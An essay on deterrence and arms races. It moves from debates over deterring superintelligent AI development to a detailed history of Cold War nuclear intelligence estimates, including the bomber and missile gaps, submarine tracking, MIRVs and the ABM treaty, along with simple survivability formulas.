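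Lonergan doubts that governments could deter AI development clearly enough to avoid such mistakes. A state has to tell its rival what not to do, and nobody knows what a decisive AI system would look like or which signs would show that one was close. Development is also gradual, so a rival may cross no obvious line. Even a finished system would not help its owner's armed forces until they had learned to use it. And if states believe that the first to build such a system will gain an enormous advantage, the threat of sabotage may not dissuade them from trying. Lonergan thinks states could more easily deter particular uses of military AI, although threats against chips, data centres and power supplies might have some effect on development.

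In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold focuses on how hard it is to see what rivals are doing. METR's work at Anthropic suggests how serious this problem is. Its researchers had the company's permission, months of internal data and interviews with staff, but were still unsure how to interpret much of what they saw. A foreign intelligence agency would usually know less and have more reason to assume the worst.

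*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) concludes that a stable standoff would require each side to have enough visibility into the other and ability to sabotage it. Better security could remove the ability to sabotage. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became highly resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. A missile aimed at a data centre might look like the start of a nuclear attack.

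Sabotage may also cause only a short delay. Iran replaced the centrifuges that Stuxnet wrecked, and after Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Saddam Hussein expanded a secret nuclear weapons programme. An AI model is easier to preserve than a reactor because its owner can keep copies in many places. Pimpale warns that attacking an AI project works only if it happens early, because by the time the lead is large, the leader will already have trained sufficiently capable systems.

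AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* argues, in reply to critics, that the attempt to build superintelligence creates these tensions with or without MAIM. This fairly answers the charge that the proposal gives states a new reason to attack each other. Governments afraid of losing their deterrents will consider sabotage whether or not anyone recommends it, and agreed warnings might make their behaviour more predictable.

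But even a well-run system of warnings would work much better for large training projects than for small secret ones. Once a state has a capable model, a few analysts in an ordinary secure building can use it to study old sonar recordings. Their work might endanger a rival's submarines without producing anything the rival could detect, so the rival would not know it had a reason to act.

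## Why do states keep racing when retaliation is secure?

If thirty surviving missiles are enough to deter an attack, a thirty-first adds very little, and a government that is sure of keeping thirty should be able to stop building. Charles Glaser, writing in Gavin's *Book Review Roundtable* on the work of Robert Jervis, estimates that a state could bring down a rival's society by destroying tens to a few hundred targets. The United States and the Soviet Union nevertheless each deployed roughly 10,000 strategic warheads during the Cold War.

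### How arsenals can grow while deterrence holds

Some of this growth is simple arithmetic. Say a state wants S launchers to survive an attack, and it expects the attack to destroy a fraction k of whatever it has. It then needs a force of

N = S / (1 − k).

With S at 30, and an attacker that assigns two warheads to each launcher, the numbers are:

| Share the attacker can destroy (k) | Launchers the state needs (N) | Launchers that survive | Warheads the attacker needs |
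|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 150 | 30 | 300 |
| 90% | 300 | 30 | 600 |
| 95% | 600 | 30 | 1,200 |

Each time the attacker halves the share of launchers that survives, the state has to double its force to keep thirty. The attacker then has twice as many targets, so it needs twice as many weapons. By the last row, each side has four times as many weapons as in the first, and the attacker still faces thirty surviving launchers.

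The attacker could decline to keep up, but many more launchers would then survive its strike. If it stays at 600 warheads while the state goes from 300 launchers to 600, it can aim only one warhead at each. If two warheads together have a 90 percent chance of destroying a launcher, and their failures are independent, each has about a 68 percent chance on its own. About 190 launchers would then survive, up from 30 before the state expanded. An attacker that cares about the difference between 30 and 190 has a reason to build more warheads, even though either number would deter it.

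The formula leaves out cheaper ways to ensure that thirty launchers survive. A state can lower k by sending launchers out of their garrisons, digging tunnels or buying decoys. If a high alert multiplied the survivors by 2.5, as in the RAND estimates for China, the surviving share at k = 95 percent would rise from 5 to 12.5 percent, and the state would need 240 launchers, not 600. An attacker also needs more warheads to destroy launchers that are on the move. Geist and Lohn (2018), in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, report that covering one mobile launcher would take three of the larger American submarine warheads or five of the smaller ones, with a flight time of ten minutes. Missile defence increases the number of launchers a state needs, doubling it if the defence stops half of the surviving missiles.

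The formula also treats k as known, but k depends on the rival's secrets. A planner who thinks the figure is probably 80 percent, but can't rule out 95, may build 600 launchers to be safe. If the true figure is 80 percent, 120 will survive. The rival, which knows what its own weapons can do, will see a force four times larger than self-defence seems to require and may question its purpose.

### What the nuclear revolution should have changed

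Jervis's *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989) gives the fullest account of why a lead in weapons should matter little. The "revolution" is mutual assured destruction, which makes an all-out war impossible to win. Jervis thought that, as a result, the superpowers should stay at peace, crises should be rare, and neither side should press its advantages very far. The outcome of disputes should also depend little on who has more weapons, nuclear or conventional.

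Other scholars have extended the list, as Avey explains. A state that nobody can defeat needs allies and strategic territory less. It can accept a trade deal that benefits its rival more than itself, since the rival can't turn the extra wealth into victory. It also has little reason to attack a rising power early.

The peace held, but much of the rest did not happen. Nina Tannenwald, another contributor to Gavin's roundtable, lists American attempts to escape vulnerability, including plans to fight limited nuclear wars, the search for superiority under Nixon, and Reagan's missile defence programme. In 2002 George W. Bush abandoned the 1972 treaty that had kept each side open to retaliation by restricting missile defences.

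Jervis knew about most of this behaviour and thought it was a mistake, because officials were applying ideas from before 1945, when a country could protect itself by destroying the enemy's forces. He also noticed that the demand for superiority could reinforce itself. American planners might see no military use for a larger arsenal but want one anyway because they thought the Soviets believed it mattered.

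Glaser, who has defended the theory for decades, argues that a state should respond vigorously if a rival's new weapons endanger its ability to retaliate. So a state that builds up from 150 launchers to 600 because k has risen is acting in a way largely consistent with the theory. It is harder to explain why a state keeps spending money to raise k when it has no realistic hope of reaching 100 percent.

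### The security dilemma

In a security dilemma, steps that one state takes for its own safety make another less safe, even if neither wants anything that belongs to the other. Jervis argued in 1978 that the problem is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when states cannot tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Nuclear weapons ought to ease the dilemma, because a state with a secure second strike need not respond when its rival builds more weapons.

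But many nuclear weapons can serve both purposes. A state can use an accurate missile to retaliate or to destroy an opponent's silo in a first strike. Surveillance can also serve both purposes. Geist and Lohn point out that the United States wants to be able to track the mobile launchers of a minor nuclear power, while Russia and China fear that the technology will develop into a threat to their own launchers.

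According to Geist and Lohn, worry about its mobile missiles seems to have led Russia to reinvest in large silo-based ones with several warheads each, a type it had once planned to give up. The silos probably wouldn't survive an attack, so Russia would have to launch the missiles while the attack was under way. Because these missiles are powerful and Russia must fire them early, they look to an American planner a lot like weapons for striking first.

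### Doubt that the stalemate will last

A state that is secure today may still build more weapons because it isn't sure it will be secure in 2045. Submarines and silos last for decades and take years to replace, so a government has to choose its forces before it knows what k will be. Of 150 launchers, thirty would survive if k were 80 percent, but only seven or eight would if it were 95 percent.

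Jervis wrote that a shield against nuclear attack was impossible "in this century if not forever". Glaser observes that the difference between the two matters a lot. If defences will never work, states have little reason to compete. If they will fail for only another decade or two, states should compete harder, and even a small chance of losing the ability to retaliate could justify a good deal of spending.

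Scholars disagree about how fragile the stalemate has been. In *The Revolution that Failed* (2020), the political scientist Brendan Rittenhouse Green studied American policy from 1969 to 1979 and found serious weaknesses in American missiles, bombers and command systems. In a roundtable review of the book (Talmadge, Cunningham and colleagues, 2021, *H-Diplo Roundtable XXIII-11*), Glaser replied that these weaknesses mattered less when the forces were considered together, because an attack timed to destroy the missiles would give the bombers warning to take off, and an attack timed to destroy the bombers would give warning to launch the missiles. Glaser found Green's case stronger for the Soviet Union, whose submarines were easier to track than outsiders knew. The Soviet Union seems to have kept its ability to retaliate partly because its silos were still hard to destroy when its submarines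 were most exposed.

That timing was lucky, and a government can't plan on it. Faster progress in AI makes the doubt more reasonable because it widens the range of values k might take during a submarine's lifetime.

### Leverage

Governments may also build weapons because they expect a better arsenal to help them in a crisis. That hope is strongest where both sides think they are defending the status quo, as over Berlin or Taiwan, because neither can count on being more resolute than the other.

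In Mahnken's *Book Review Roundtable* on Green's book, Green adds that false beliefs can be useful in a crisis. A state that correctly believes neither side can win has good reason to back down, while one that wrongly thinks it is ahead will hold firm. States therefore watch what their rivals believe and try to influence it. In 1975, American intelligence judged that the Soviet Union probably expected its shelters to preserve a political and economic leadership through a nuclear war. That expectation worried officials whether or not the shelters would have worked.

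Green also thinks a state can gain from racing without escaping the stalemate. It might discourage rivals from starting challenges, or push them into spending money on the kinds of weapons they make badly.

A small advantage seems unlikely to produce much leverage. In the brinkmanship formula, a government with 10 at stake and 1,000 to lose will accept up to a 0.99 percent risk of war. If new weapons cut its expected loss by a tenth, it will accept up to 1.10 percent. That changes the result only if the rival's limit falls between those two figures. Fiona Cunningham, a specialist on Chinese nuclear strategy, found no explanation in Green's evidence of how American leaders expected to get leverage while the Soviet Union could still destroy American cities. Jasen Castillo, who is sympathetic to Green, also expects the bargaining advantage to be small as long as some retaliation is likely. Green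 answers that nobody can know in advance how much superiority would be enough.

### Damage limitation

Damage limitation makes an arms race much harder to stop. A state that only wants to retaliate can base its requirements on the number of targets it would have to destroy to ruin its rival, which barely changes from year to year. If it also wants to limit damage to itself, it has to base them on the number of launchers its rival has, so it needs more weapons whenever the rival builds more launchers.

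If two states build only single-warhead missiles and each wants two warheads for every launcher the other has, they can't both succeed, because each would need twice as many missiles as the other. Putting several warheads on each missile lets both reach that ratio but creates a worse problem. If each side has 300 missiles with three warheads apiece, whichever fires first can aim 900 warheads at 300 launchers.

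Damage limitation also gives the weaker state a reason to want more than a minimal force. Lieber and Press argue, in Avey's summary, that the Soviet Union's small arsenal in the 1950s made an American attack less likely. But if war had broken out for some other reason, the United States would have rushed to destroy those weapons, and the Soviet Union would have suffered far more damage as a result.

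### Allies

If Denis Healey was right that allies are much harder to convince than enemies, an arsenal big enough to deter Moscow may still be too small to reassure Europe. A larger and more varied arsenal may make American promises easier to believe and keep an ally from building its own bomb.

In Mahnken's roundtable, Castillo guesses that the arms race would still have happened if the United States had never promised to defend Europe, but with much less intensity. In the late 1970s, for example, American officials at first saw no threat in a new Soviet missile aimed at Europe, and changed their minds after West Germany and others pressed them.

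Green concludes that the United States probably has to give up some of its commitments if it wants to avoid a new arms race. The places it has promised to defend lie close to its rivals and matter more to them than to the United States, so it lacks an advantage in resolve and needs one in weapons to keep those commitments.

### Politicians, generals and contractors

Weapons programmes also create jobs, careers and profits, and many supporters of Jervis's theory blame the arms race on the people who benefit from them. In their view, presidents might have settled for less, but the armed forces wanted larger arsenals and budgets, and members of Congress wanted contracts for their districts.

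Scott Sagan of Stanford gives an example of a military organisation undermining government policy. In 1974 the Nixon administration ordered plans for limited nuclear strikes that would spare major Soviet cities, so that Soviet leaders would have something left to lose. Officials discovered in the 1980s that the military's targeting staff had quietly defined "city" so narrowly that an attack meant to spare the cities would have obliterated all of them.

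Green accepts the facts but reads them differently. Civilians wanted options for fighting a limited war, while the military preferred its single enormous attack, which is closer to what a believer in mutual assured destruction would plan for. Green also looked for signs that the arms industry had shaped the preferences of the White House and Congress, and found few.

Domestic politics may have influenced how the United States competed more than whether it did. American leaders doubted that Congress would pay to match the Soviet command economy missile for missile, but they were confident in American technology. They therefore tried to limit the number of weapons by treaty while continuing to improve their quality. A state can exploit such a technological advantage only if it has already decided to compete.

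### Telling the causes apart

A rising warhead count fits all six explanations, so it can't show which of them is right. Other evidence can help:

| Cause | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|
| Security dilemma | The state responds to what its rival builds, and accepts equal limits if inspectors can check them |
| Doubt about the future | It pays for research and several ways of basing missiles before any threat has appeared |
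| Leverage | It shows off new weapons, and refuses limits on the ones it makes best |
| Damage limitation | It buys accuracy, sensors and interceptors, and its warheads keep pace with the rival's launchers |
| Allies | It builds after an ally loses confidence, and cuts back when a commitment ends |
| Domestic interests | Spending follows budgets and elections, and continues after the threat has gone |

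By this test, fear alone doesn't explain American behaviour in the 1970s. James Schlesinger, then Secretary of Defense, told his British counterpart that cruise missiles were attractive partly because they made arms control harder to verify. A government that only wanted to be safe from attack should have seen that as a drawback, unless it had already given up on agreements.

Britain and France have kept much smaller nuclear forces than the United States, as the theory of the nuclear revolution would predict, and neither has nearly as many distant allies. They are also much poorer than the United States and have its protection, so the comparison can't cleanly show which of these factors explains their smaller forces.

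China kept a small force for decades and showed little interest in matching the superpowers. Cunningham wrote in 2021 that a book testing the theory on China would probably have to be called "The Revolution that Succeeded". China has since been expanding its force quickly. Avey judged in 2023 that it still seemed to be following its old policy of assured retaliation, with more weapons to make retaliation certain. In the formula's terms, S may have stayed the same while China's estimate of k rose. China's next purchases would be better evidence. More tunnels and mobile launchers would support that reading, and a large investment in hunting American submarines would count against it.

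Cunningham thinks the question of why states race matters for Jervis's whole theory. If most states race only because they fear losing their ability to retaliate, and the United States is unusual in pursuing an advantage, then American policy may be driving much of the competition. The United States would then be the exception to the theory, which would still hold fairly well for other states.

### Is racing a mistake?

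In *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution* (2020), Lieber and Press argue that the exception is larger. They argue that states struggle to reach a stalemate and to keep it as technology improves. Even a stalemate doesn't reliably prevent a conventional attack, so a state with weaker conventional forces may plan to use nuclear weapons first, which requires a larger and more varied arsenal. They also doubt that leaders still misunderstand the basic facts of the nuclear age after seventy-five years.

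Craig and Amadae think a policy can last for decades without being sensible. Their example is America's thirty-year refusal to recognise communist China, which most historians now regard as a mistake driven mainly by domestic politics. They also object that Lieber and Press treat "states" as single actors. Military staffs made plans to win a nuclear war throughout the Cold War, but the political leaders who would have had to carry them out avoided direct confrontations after the Cuban missile crisis.

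Sagan defends the theory in another way, arguing that leaders' failure to follow its advice can't show that the advice was bad. Jervis, Glaser and their colleague Kenneth Waltz were advising governments, not predicting what they would do, and they openly complained that governments weren't listening. Waltz, for example, wrote of "decades of fuzzy thinking in high places".

Green replies that such advice still implies a prediction. If there is no rational case for racing, states must race for irrational reasons. He believes he has found a rational case, thousands of pages of documents in which officials act on it, and little evidence of the irrational causes that the theory's supporters usually name.

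Green is more persuasive here, but he proves less than his title suggests. If restraint confirms the theory and racing shows only that leaders are confused, no behaviour could count against the theory. However, documents can show that officials had reasons for racing without showing that those reasons were good. To show that, Green would need cases in which racing gained a state something, and the evidence from crises is thin. He himself thinks the United States came close to escaping the stalemate but never did.

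Sagan proposes judging the theory by its warnings instead, and asking whether the search for counterforce weapons made an accidental war more likely. The evidence here is also mixed. American submarine hunters pushed Soviet missile submarines back towards their own coast, which threatened the Soviet deterrent but also gave the United States more warning of a surprise attack. Green notes that some Soviet submarines kept patrolling off the American coast.

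Both sides accept that nuclear weapons have made major war between their owners less likely. Avey finds it odd that the critics concede this so easily. If the theory was wrong about arms races, crises and alliances, it may be wrong about peace too, and changes in trade or in attitudes to war could partly explain the peace.

### What rivals believe AI can do

A defender decides how many launchers to build based on its estimate of how many an attacker could destroy, even though the attacker's true ability determines how many would survive a war. RAND explored what this means for AI at three workshops in May and June 2017, each with 15 to 19 people from fields such as AI, nuclear security and government. Geist and Lohn, who reported the results, conclude that AI's effect on nuclear strategy depends "as much or more" on what adversaries think it can do as on what it can actually do.

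Geist and Lohn's main example is a system for tracking mobile launchers. Decoys or gaps in its data might defeat it in a real war, but it could still frighten a rival that has no way to test it. They suggest that a system that nearly works could be more dangerous than one that works. The rival would have good reason to fear a disarming strike but would still be able to respond by firing its weapons early or building more.

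The experts at the workshops couldn't agree on what such a system would be able to do. One group, mostly nuclear specialists, concluded that AI could let a state find and target an opponent's retaliatory forces. Another group, which included a prominent expert on generative adversarial networks (in which one program learns to make fakes that fool another), thought states would always be able to trick this kind of software. AI has improved enormously since 2017. This hasn't made a rival's secret system any easier to judge from outside, but it has probably made the first group's alarming conclusion easier to believe.

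A mistaken belief could set off the whole sequence in the table. Suppose the leading state can destroy 80 percent of its rival's launchers, but the rival has read about the leader's AI and assumes 95 percent. The rival builds 600 launchers when 150 would have been enough. The leader counts 600 launchers, perhaps without knowing why the rival built them, and decides it needs 1,200 warheads.

The leader would find it hard to correct the mistake. To prove that its system misses a fifth of the launchers, it would have to reveal which ones it can see, and the rival might still suspect it of keeping a better system secret. The leader also may not want to correct the mistake, since the rival's fear could win the leader concessions. If the rival later learns the truth, it will still have 600 launchers, and the leader's planners will still have to count them.

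## What happened when states feared they had become vulnerable?

The United States twice prepared for a Soviet lead that did not exist, first in bombers and then in missiles. The Soviet Union was slow to notice that American submarines were following its own. Declassified records show that each side's fears matched poorly with what the other side actually had.

American analysts had been naming dates of greatest danger since the Cold War began. Raymond Garthoff worked on Soviet estimates at the CIA and later became a historian of the Cold War. His *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* describes estimates from the late 1940s and early 1950s that usually put the worst case eighteen months to two years ahead, with the date moving later as the years passed. In August 1950 the CIA credited the Soviet Union with 25 atomic bombs, when the Soviets had no stockpile of ready weapons.

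### The bomber gap

On 13 July 1955, American air attachés in Moscow watched the Soviet air force show off its new long-range jet bomber, which NATO called the Bison. They counted 28 in three formations. Analysts in US Air Force intelligence assumed that the Soviets had about twice that many and that the factory was building them quickly.

The crews had probably flown the same Bison bombers past more than once. *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, an official CIA history, puts the real number at ten, apparently every Bison then in existence. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, by Bird and Bird, reprints a chapter by the journalist Fred Kaplan, who treats the trick as an unconfirmed theory.

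In March 1956, American intelligence agencies expected the Soviet Union to have 400 Bison and 300 propeller-driven Bear bombers by mid-1959. It never had more than about 150 heavy bombers, plus 50 that it used as tankers to refuel bombers in flight. Analysts had also forecast up to 850 tankers, but the Soviet Union acquired about 70.

The analysts admitted in the 1956 estimate that their evidence was fragmentary and that they had relied partly on judgements of what Soviet leaders would think they needed. American targeting studies suggested that a country would need about 500 long-range bombers to hit every important target in the United States, so analysts assumed that Soviet planners wanted a similar number. But Soviet planners also worried about the American and allied bases close to their borders, and they built more than twice as many medium-range bombers as the 700 or so that American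 analysts expected.

The CIA's economists found the mistake in the bomber estimate by studying tail numbers. They had no authority to estimate Soviet forces, but they could estimate what the Soviet Union spent on them, so they had a reason to study the Bison factory in Moscow. The Air Force assumed that the factory built bombers in batches of ten. In the attachés' photographs, however, the tail numbers ended in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 or 30 to 34, and never in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. If the batches held ten and the attachés had photographed twelve bombers (an assumed figure) at random, the chance that all twelve would come from the first half of a batch was less than 1 in 4,000. The economists concluded that the batches held five, so the factory was producing about half as many bombers as estimated.

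Air Force officers replied that the sample was too small. They also had a large stake in the estimate, because a big Soviet bomber force justified a big American one. The Army, which competed with the Air Force for money, sided with the CIA. In July 1956 the U-2, a new high-altitude spy plane, photographed nine Soviet bomber bases, and the pictures showed no Bisons. By 1958 analysts had cut their forecasts close to the actual numbers.

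By then Congress had given the Air Force about $900 million more than President Eisenhower had asked for. The United States eventually built more than 700 B-52 bombers, though it would probably have built many of them anyway. The Soviet Union does not appear to have won anything from the West by seeming to have more bombers than it did.

### The missile gap

Most analysts concluded from the missing bombers that the Soviet Union had switched to missiles, rather than doubting that it wanted a huge force for attacking the United States. The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first satellite, that October. Kaplan says that Air Force intelligence more or less replaced the word "bombers" with "ICBMs" and kept the old figure of 500.

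The table compares American forecasts of how many launchers the Soviet Union would have with the number it actually had. The forecasts are those reported by Garthoff and by the CIA history in Bird and Bird's collection.

| Forecast made in | For | Soviet ICBM launchers expected | Actual number |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | mid-1961 | up to 500 | 4 |
| February 1960 | mid-1961 | 140–200 | 4 |
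| February 1960 | mid-1963 | 350–450 | 91 |
| June 1961 | mid-1962 | 100–200 | 38 |
| October 1964 | mid-1970 | 400–700 | 1,371 |
| October 1965 | mid-1975 | 500–1,000 | 1,601 |

The first Soviet ICBM was a good rocket, but it was impractical as a weapon because crews could not keep it fuelled for long and it needed an enormous amount of support equipment. Soviet leaders therefore deployed only a handful and waited for a better missile. American analysts noticed a long pause in testing during 1958 and 1959 but disagreed about the reason. The CIA, Army and Navy suspected technical trouble. The Air Force thought testing had stopped because the missile was ready, and that deployment had already begun.

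Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the second reading. In February 1959 he announced that the Soviet Union had organised mass production of ICBMs, and CIA analysts accepted this as fact in a paper that June. The tests were real, so he only had to exaggerate how far the missile programme had got.

The estimates also followed the interests of the people making them. For mid-1963, the Air Force forecast about 700 Soviet launchers, the CIA 400, and the Army and Navy 200. A large Soviet missile force would have strengthened the Air Force's claim on the budget at the Army's and Navy's expense. But self-interest can't be the whole explanation, because even the lowest of these forecasts was more than twice the true figure. Even the Air Force agreed in February 1960 that the Soviets were unlikely to have more than 200 launchers by mid-1961, according to the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate*.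 British analysts, working from much the same raw intelligence, estimated Soviet ICBMs more accurately than the Americans did, and shorter-range missiles less accurately, which suggests that assumptions mattered as much as information.

Politicians and contractors added to the alarm. Thomas Lanphier, who worked for the company that built America's Atlas missile, told Senator Stuart Symington that the Soviet Union was testing far more missiles than the CIA had reported. Symington, a former Air Force secretary who hoped to become president, took the claim to the CIA's director, Allen Dulles. When Dulles defended lower estimates before a Senate committee in January 1960, senators accused the administration of switching its estimates from what the Soviets could build to what they probably intended to build. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap that year and won the presidency.

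The CIA's *Talking Paper on Intelligence Aspects of the "Missile Gap"* (1968) acknowledges that the estimates contributed to the crisis but denies that they caused it. It blames the shock of the Soviet launches and public comparisons between the missiles the Soviet Union might build and those the United States planned to build. The CIA had obvious reasons to say this, but the comparisons were unfair to the United States because they set a worst-case Soviet estimate against American plans.

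### How satellites settled it

Analysts could disprove the missile gap only by showing that the Soviet Union had no large missile force hidden anywhere in the biggest country on Earth. By April 1960 they had examined about 95 suspected launch locations and confirmed only one, the test range at Tyuratam in Kazakhstan. The CIA estimated that deploying 500 missiles would take up to half a million construction workers, and that many workers would have been hard to hide. The Air Force answered that U-2 pilots had not photographed most of the country.

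Whether that was a good answer depends on how much of the country they had covered. If a rival has n launch complexes scattered at random, and photographs cover a fraction c of the places where they could be, the chance of missing all of them is

(1 − c)^n.

Suppose there were 20 complexes. With a tenth of the country photographed, the chance of missing every one would be about 12 percent, so finding nothing would be only mild evidence against a large force. With half photographed, it would be about one in a million. (Real complexes cluster along railways, and cloud or a blurred picture can hide one, so the evidence was weaker than this.)

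American satellites produced that jump in coverage. The CIA's CORONA programme returned its first usable photographs in August 1960, on the fourteenth attempt. That one flight photographed more Soviet territory than all 24 U-2 missions over the country. The pictures were much less detailed than the U-2's, but over the following year analysts used them to rule out one suspected site after another. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and Britain, told his handlers in the spring of 1961 that Khrushchev's missile force was largely a bluff. In September the agencies cut their estimate of existing launchers to between 10 and 25.

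The United States had already begun responding. In December 1957 it offered NATO allies medium-range missiles to make up for the supposed Soviet lead. Kennedy later agreed to withdraw the ones placed in Turkey. His administration learned early in 1961 that the Soviet lead was probably a myth, but it still built up a force of 1,000 Minuteman missiles and 41 missile submarines. In 1967 Robert McNamara, defense secretary under Kennedy and then Lyndon Johnson, said that the United States would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had known what the Soviet Union was planning.

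Khrushchev gained a few years of prestige from the bluff, and it may have helped him press his demands over Berlin. But it ultimately left him worse off, because it helped provoke an American build-up that he couldn't match. He sent missiles to Cuba in 1962 partly to make up for the Soviet Union's shortage of long-range ones. In December 1960 the head of Air Force intelligence had warned that within 24 months the Soviets might feel strong enough to make the United States choose between war and backing down. The Cuban crisis came within that period, but Garthoff points out that it grew out of Soviet weakness and that the Soviet Union backed down.

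Satellites did much less to improve long-range forecasts. By 1964 analysts could count silos as they were dug, and their short-term forecasts were accurate. They predicted 205 to 235 launchers for mid-1964, according to a document in the State Department's archive, and the true figure was 209. But they assumed Soviet leaders would be satisfied with a few hundred missiles because that was enough to deter an attack. The United States had decided on more than a thousand for the same purpose. The Soviet Union had passed a thousand by 1970, and the underestimates made American officials more willing to believe the worst over the next decade.

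### Tracking Soviet submarines

The Soviet Union had better grounds for fear. In *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (2015), Austin Long and Brendan Green argue that the United States could track Soviet missile submarines far better than most scholars have recognized. They also argue that it had some success tracking mobile missiles on land.

Soviet geography and short-range missiles helped the American trackers. The Yankee-class submarines that entered service in the late 1960s carried missiles with a range of roughly 2,400 to 3,000 kilometres, so they had to cross most of the Atlantic or Pacific to threaten American cities. On the way into the Atlantic they passed near lines of microphones that the US Navy had laid on the seabed. Analysts on shore used these to estimate a submarine's position, and aircraft or an attack submarine then searched the area. Once an American crew had found the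 Yankee, it could follow from behind, where the noise of the Yankee's propellers made it hard for the Soviet crew to hear anything. In 1978 the USS *Batfish* followed one for 44 days.

American divers also attached a recording device to a Soviet naval telephone cable in the Sea of Okhotsk in the early 1970s. It stayed there until Ronald Pelton, a former National Security Agency employee, sold the secret to the KGB in 1980.

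One long pursuit does not show that the United States could have sunk every Soviet missile submarine at once, and the Soviet Union also had hundreds of missiles in silos.

Soviet planners made some of the right changes before they knew how exposed their submarines were. In the early 1970s the Soviet Union introduced Delta-class submarines, whose missiles could travel about 7,800 kilometres. These submarines could strike much of the United States from the Barents Sea without passing the American underwater microphones, and the Soviet navy began protecting them there with ships, aircraft and attack submarines. Soviet submarines also became much quieter. In the early 1980s the Japanese company Toshiba Machine illegally sold a Soviet shipyard computer-controlled tools for making quieter propellers, but work on quieter submarines had started earlier, partly as a result of the secrets that John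 Walker sold.

In a second article, *The MAD Who Wasn't There* (2017), Green and Long use Soviet and Warsaw Pact sources to argue that Soviet leaders took the nuclear balance seriously and were not confident that they would always be able to retaliate. They had reasons to worry besides submarines, including the growing accuracy of American missiles. The Soviet Union put long-range missiles on trucks and trains, prepared to launch on warning, and built the Perimeter system so that it could retaliate even if its leaders were killed.

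The United States did benefit from its lead in submarine tracking, because Soviet ships guarding missile submarines in the Barents Sea could not attack convoys in the Atlantic. By 1985 the US Navy had 96 attack submarines in the Atlantic and Pacific, and in 1986 it announced that they would hunt Soviet missile submarines in their protected waters from the start of a war, as Stefanick describes. But there is no known case in which Moscow gave up a political demand because its submarines were exposed.

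### Missile defence, multiple warheads and the 1972 treaty

In the 1960s the Soviet Union began to build missile defences around Moscow. American analysts expected the system to spread, and by the end of the decade thought it might grow to as many as 7,000 interceptor launchers. The Soviet Union finished 64 launchers around Moscow. Some analysts also wrongly suspected that a new Soviet anti-aircraft missile was secretly meant to shoot down missiles, because it seemed badly designed for stopping American bombers.

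The United States responded with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles, or MIRVs, which let one missile send several warheads to different targets. A defence designed to stop one warhead per missile would face three or ten. Fear of Soviet defences was only one reason for MIRVs. The military also liked them because they let it attack more Soviet silos without buying more missiles.

President Nixon wanted money for a missile defense to protect American silos, and his officials pressed the CIA to support the case. In 1969 the defense secretary, Melvin Laird, warned that a large new Soviet missile, the SS-9, could threaten a first strike. The CIA judged that the version with three warheads could not aim them at separate targets. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, asked the agency to reconsider. The analysts changed some of the wording but kept their finding. Laird's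 office then objected to the CIA's statement that the Soviet Union would not find it feasible to attack the United States without suffering unacceptable retaliation, and the agency's director removed it. The State Department's analysts put it back as a dissent. Within about a year everyone agreed that the SS-9 did not have separately aimed warheads.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited the United States and the Soviet Union to two defended areas each, with 100 interceptors per area, and a 1974 amendment cut that to one area each. The treaty is the clearest Cold War case of both superpowers giving up a capability that might have made them safer from each other. The United States closed its only site in 1976, within months of finishing it, and neither country built a nationwide defence in the thirty years the treaty lasted.

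However, the treaty didn't limit MIRVs, even though it had removed one of the main reasons for them. The United States was years ahead and didn't want to give up its lead. A limit on MIRVs would also have been harder to verify, because a satellite can photograph a radar the size of an office block but can't see how many warheads are inside a missile's nose. A later agreement, which the United States never ratified, dealt with this by counting any missile of a type that had been tested with MIRVs as carrying them. By 1980 the United States had about 9,200 strategic warheads and the Soviet Union 6,000. By 1990 they had 12,700 and 10,700.

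The superpowers could therefore agree on limits where violations would be visible and neither side expected to gain much by racing. Even then, the likelihood of being caught did not always prevent violations. In 1983 American satellites found a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow one. The Soviet Union denied the violation until 1989, when it admitted it and agreed to dismantle the radar.

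### The window of vulnerability

MIRVs soon became a danger to the United States, which had deployed them first. The Soviet Union began fielding its own in 1975. Its largest missile, the SS-18, could carry ten warheads, so 211 SS-18s could have carried two warheads for each of America's 1,054 ICBM silos. Whether those warheads would have destroyed the silos depended mainly on their accuracy.

Suppose a warhead can destroy a silo from a distance R, and half of all warheads land within a distance C of the target. The chance that the silo survives one warhead is then

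0.5^((R / C)²).

If R is 300 metres and C is 250, a silo has about a 37 percent chance of surviving one warhead and a 14 percent chance of surviving two. An attack with two warheads per silo would leave about 136 of 1,000 silos. If C is really 350 metres, it would leave about 361. An intelligence agency that misjudges C by 100 metres can therefore get the number of surviving silos wrong by a factor of more than two, even if every Soviet missile works.

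American analysts did overestimate Soviet accuracy, after tests in late 1977 and early 1978 that seemed to go unusually well. The date on which they expected the Minuteman force to be in serious danger kept moving:

| Estimate issued in | Expected date of serious danger to Minuteman |
|---|---|
| January 1974 | by 1982 |
| November 1974 | 1981–85 |
| 1978 | 1980–81 |
| 1985 | early 1990s |

Outside critics had already accused the CIA of complacency. In 1976 the agency's director, George H. W. Bush, let a panel known as Team B, led by the historian Richard Pipes, examine the same secret evidence and write a rival estimate. Team B forecast that the Soviet Union would have 500 Backfire bombers by 1984, but it had 235. The panel also expected a mobile missile defence that never appeared. It found no evidence of a Soviet programme to detect submarines without sonar, and treated that absence as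 ominous. Garthoff, who strongly disapproved of the exercise, concludes that virtually all of Team B's criticisms were wrong. But he also finds that it had little direct effect on later estimates, and that the mistaken accuracy figures came from the Soviet tests, not from Team B.

Other fears of the period were also exaggerated. From 1976 to 1983 American officials believed that Soviet military spending was growing by 4 or 5 percent a year. CIA analysts concluded in 1982 that the real figure was about 2 percent, with almost no growth in spending on weapons. Some officials feared that Soviet shelters would let the country survive a nuclear war. The CIA calculated that an attack without much warning would immediately kill about 85 million people. Fully evacuating the cities would reduce this to 15 million, but an evacuation on that scale would have given the United States plenty of warning.

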